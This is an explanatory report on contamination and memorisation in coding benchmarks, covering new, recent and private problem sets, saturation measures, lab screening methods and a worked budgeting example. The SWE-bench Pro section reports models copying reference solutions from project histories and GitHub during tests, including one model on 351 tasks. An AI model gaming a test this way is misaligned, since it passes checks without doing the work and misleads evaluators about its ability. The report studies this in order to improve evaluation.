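Matton and colleagues commissioned Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP) without trying to match the difficulty of an old test. The writers, who all had experience of competitive programming, had to find problems that a strong model could not solve. They could take ideas from textbooks that weren't freely available online, but could not copy exercises. Reviewers rejected about a third of the drafts as unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous. GPT-4o solved 63% of the final set, compared with 90% of HumanEval. Because the writers were looking for hard problems, this drop is weak evidence of memorisation.

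Writing new problems is expensive. Matton and colleagues estimate that a single good example can cost dozens of dollars or more, whereas UniCode generates a problem for about 4 cents. But newly written problems are not variants of one another, so each should add about as much information as an unrelated problem.

### Problems newer than the model

Collecting recent problems takes less work than writing new ones, because other people have already written them. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) introduced a set of programming problems that its makers planned to keep updating, and reported signs of contamination in existing models and possible overfitting to HumanEval. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that keeps collecting new bug reports. Its team runs every model with the same prompts and the same simple agent program, so differences in set-up don't affect the ranking, but some models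 might do better with tools designed for them.

Both remain standard examples of this approach, and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites them among current defences against contamination. SWE-rebench was still useful in 2026, when the SchrodingerRepo study took 110 issues from it that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. But problems in a live benchmark are only new for a while. The LiveCodeBench problems that UniCode altered dated from 2023 and early 2024, so they are ordinary public problems for a model trained in 2026.

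The supply of new problems can also be small. To test how well models review code, Kumar (2026) collected about 3,000 proposed code changes from a six-month window for *SWE-PRBench* and kept 350 after filtering. Kumar advises using only changes merged after each model's training data ended. For a model with a cutoff halfway through the window, that might leave about 175. If the model got 70% of them right, the score would have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Two models with different cutoffs would also face different problems, unless the tester used only changes merged after both cutoffs.

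A later date does not guarantee a new problem. A contest next month could ask for the longest series of ever-higher camps on a climber's route, which is the old exercise of finding the longest increasing sequence in a list of numbers. A model may have seen its solution thousands of times. A new bug report may describe a fault that another project fixed years ago. A team can look for such cases by searching older material by meaning, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with Olmo 3's training data. It can also be unclear whether a problem is newer than a model's training data, since developers don't always publish when that data ends.

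Dated sets can also differ in difficulty. Contest organisers may set harder problems one year than the next, and older benchmarks have often been filtered in ways that newer collections haven't. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains only bug reports that engineers judged clear enough.

In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such differences from Liang and colleagues' file-finding test, in which models name the file that a fix changes. They paired SWE-bench Verified tasks with other fixes of similar size from the same project, made within a year of each other. They then removed pairs in which either bug report named the file or both fixes addressed the same issue, which left 100 of the 199 pairs.

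GPT-4.1 found a correct file in 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the matched ones. The 95% interval for the 10-point gap runs from −3 to 23 points, so the result is inconclusive. Matching made the comparison fairer but left too few pairs to detect a moderate effect. Both sets of tasks also used old fixes, any of which the model might have seen.

### Keeping a test private

Unpublished test items can't spread through public copies. For ExpertCrowd-SWE, engineers wrote 100 new coding tasks for projects they knew, and the team published 24 and withheld 76. The engineers could not use bugs already fixed in public, and most tasks start from versions of the projects dated August or September 2026. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 67.3% and 63.7%.

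This protects the solutions, but a model may still know the projects well, because all but one or two of the tasks use public open-source code. The team also chose the final tasks because current models found them hard, so the scores are a poor basis for comparison with older benchmarks.

Testing a commercial model also means sending it the problems. The GSM1k team thought companies would probably not train on them, but held back a few finished problems in case they did. The team also kept the rest private, and promised to release everything by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Matton and colleagues published Less Basic Python Problems at once, although they expected it to leak. They argued that with a hidden test, outsiders can't examine a model's failures and must trust that the problems are sound.

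### Do private tests stay useful for longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks to find out which kinds stop distinguishing between the best models, a condition called saturation. They measured how close the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, are compared with the uncertainty in their difference:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

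SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, calculated as if a test with n items had only √n items. The index is 1 when the scores are equal and approaches 0 as the difference grows. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, and benchmarks built from templates did not differ significantly from the rest. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which is smaller for larger tests.

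Only four of the benchmarks were private. If two of them were saturated, the 95% interval for the share of private benchmarks that saturate would run from about 7% to 93%. With so few private benchmarks, a study could easily miss a real benefit of privacy.

Saturation and contamination are different outcomes. A private test can saturate without a leak if the best models all learn the skill it measures. Contamination can also make a benchmark look less saturated. Suppose five models each solve 60% of a 400-item test, so the saturation index is 1. If the test then leaks to one model and its score rises to 90%, the index drops to 0.004. The benchmark now appears to separate the models very well, but only because one of them has seen the answers. So similar saturation in public and private tests does not show that keeping tests private fails to prevent leaks.

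### What happened to SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, because it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. SWE-bench Pro has public, held-out and commercial parts, and its tasks require larger changes. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% in the paper that introduced the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025).

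The benchmark's makers favoured projects with licences that restrict reuse, hoping model developers would leave them out of training data. *AgentSeal*, an audit of how much of the benchmark is publicly available, points out that a licence doesn't fully control where copies go.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, while others were so weak that incomplete fixes passed. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of those passes, and good guesses or memorised fixes might explain others.

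Models could also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Rewording the problems or using more recent ones would not prevent this if models can still reach the solutions.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the public tasks and discarded 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the 200 tasks that automated audits had flagged. When one engineer rewrote an instruction, another had to solve the task from the new text alone. The team also cut off agents' internet access, after one model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

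Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and even the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%. The repairs account for part of the rise, since some correct solutions had previously failed. But Dan and colleagues note that the fixes were public before the models were trained, and that blocking the internet doesn't stop a model from recalling them. The benchmark is now nearly saturated, and we cannot tell from its scores how much memorisation contributes.

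In September 2026, Morph, a software vendor, listed top scores of 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the private commercial ones, both by Muse Spark 1.1. Leakage could explain the 10-point gap, but the private tasks could also be harder or include a different share of broken ones. The audits covered the public tasks, where outsiders could check the tests.

Variants would not have prevented most of these problems. If a test rejects correct solutions, it will also reject correct solutions to a reworded or renamed version of the task. A team therefore needs to check its base samples before making variants from them.

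### How laboratories screen their own scores

Some developers now check their reported results for memorised solutions. *Benchmark Contamination* summarises the method for SWE-bench in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A Claude model compares each generated fix with the reference fix and estimates the probability that the tested model had memorised the solution. Copied comments and distinctive code raise the estimate, but code that any competent programmer would write does not. If a problem is flagged for any model, Anthropic removes it from every model's score and compares the models again. For other benchmarks, Anthropic's method depends partly on whether it can make variants of equal difficulty.

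Removing flagged problems lowers scores almost automatically, because a fix that matches the reference will usually pass. For example, if a model solves 400 of 500 problems and the screen flags 50 of those 400, its score falls from 80% to 77.8% (350 out of 450), even if every flag was a false alarm. Comparing models is therefore more useful than looking at the fall in one model's score.

According to a footnote quoted in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, Claude Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6 when Anthropic excluded problems with signs of memorisation. The headline score of 64.3% still included those problems, and the announcement did not identify them, so readers could not recalculate the scores of other companies' models without them.

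Screens of this kind also need to be tested. Yang and colleagues tried a simpler screen that looks for exact lines from the reference fix, but could not establish that it catches enough real cases of memorisation. It flagged two of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers, and human reviewers judged both to be false alarms. A language model used as the screen may judge better, but a low flag rate is reassuring only if the screen reliably finds memorised fixes in a model known to have them.

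Besides questioning models about leaked tasks, OpenAI recommends password-protecting published test files and marking them with canary strings, unique pieces of text that developers can search for and filter out. Neither measure helps once someone has copied a problem without its canary string.

### A worked choice with 200 base problems

Suppose a team has 200 short programming problems that have been public for years, and 240 hours of expert time. It wants to know whether a new model's score depends on having seen the problems. Software can draft variants for a few cents to a few dollars each, so expert time is the main limit. An expert needs half an hour to check a variant, one hour to check a recent problem, and three hours to write and check a new one.

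The team should first check one variant of each base problem, which takes 100 hours. It can spend the other 140 in three ways:

| Use of the remaining 140 hours | What the team gets | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| More variants | 280 extra variants of the same 200 problems | 2.7 points for the score on variants, down from 3.2 |
| New private problems | 40 problems, each with a variant | 6.9 points for the excess drop |
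| Recent public problems | 93 problems, each with a variant | 5.0 points for the excess drop |

The excess drop is how much more the model's score falls on variants of the old problems than on variants of the unseen ones. These figures are based on assumed values: a model score of 70%, a ρ of 0.5 within a family, and a standard deviation of 40 points for the change from an original to its variant.

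More variants add a little precision but no control. For one model with a known training cutoff, the recent problems are the best choice. An excess of 13 points, like the one VeRA found for AIME 2024, would be 2.6 standard errors from zero with the recent problems but only 1.9 with the private ones. The two sets don't need to be equally hard, because the team compares each problem with its own variant. However, the model must solve enough of the recent problems that its score could fall on their variants.

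The choice changes if the team also plans to test later models. It would have to replace the recent problems for each new generation, taking another 140 hours each time. If it instead spent two rounds' worth of work, 280 hours, on private problems, it would have 80 of them and a standard error of 5.3 points, and it could reuse them for the third generation unless they had leaked.
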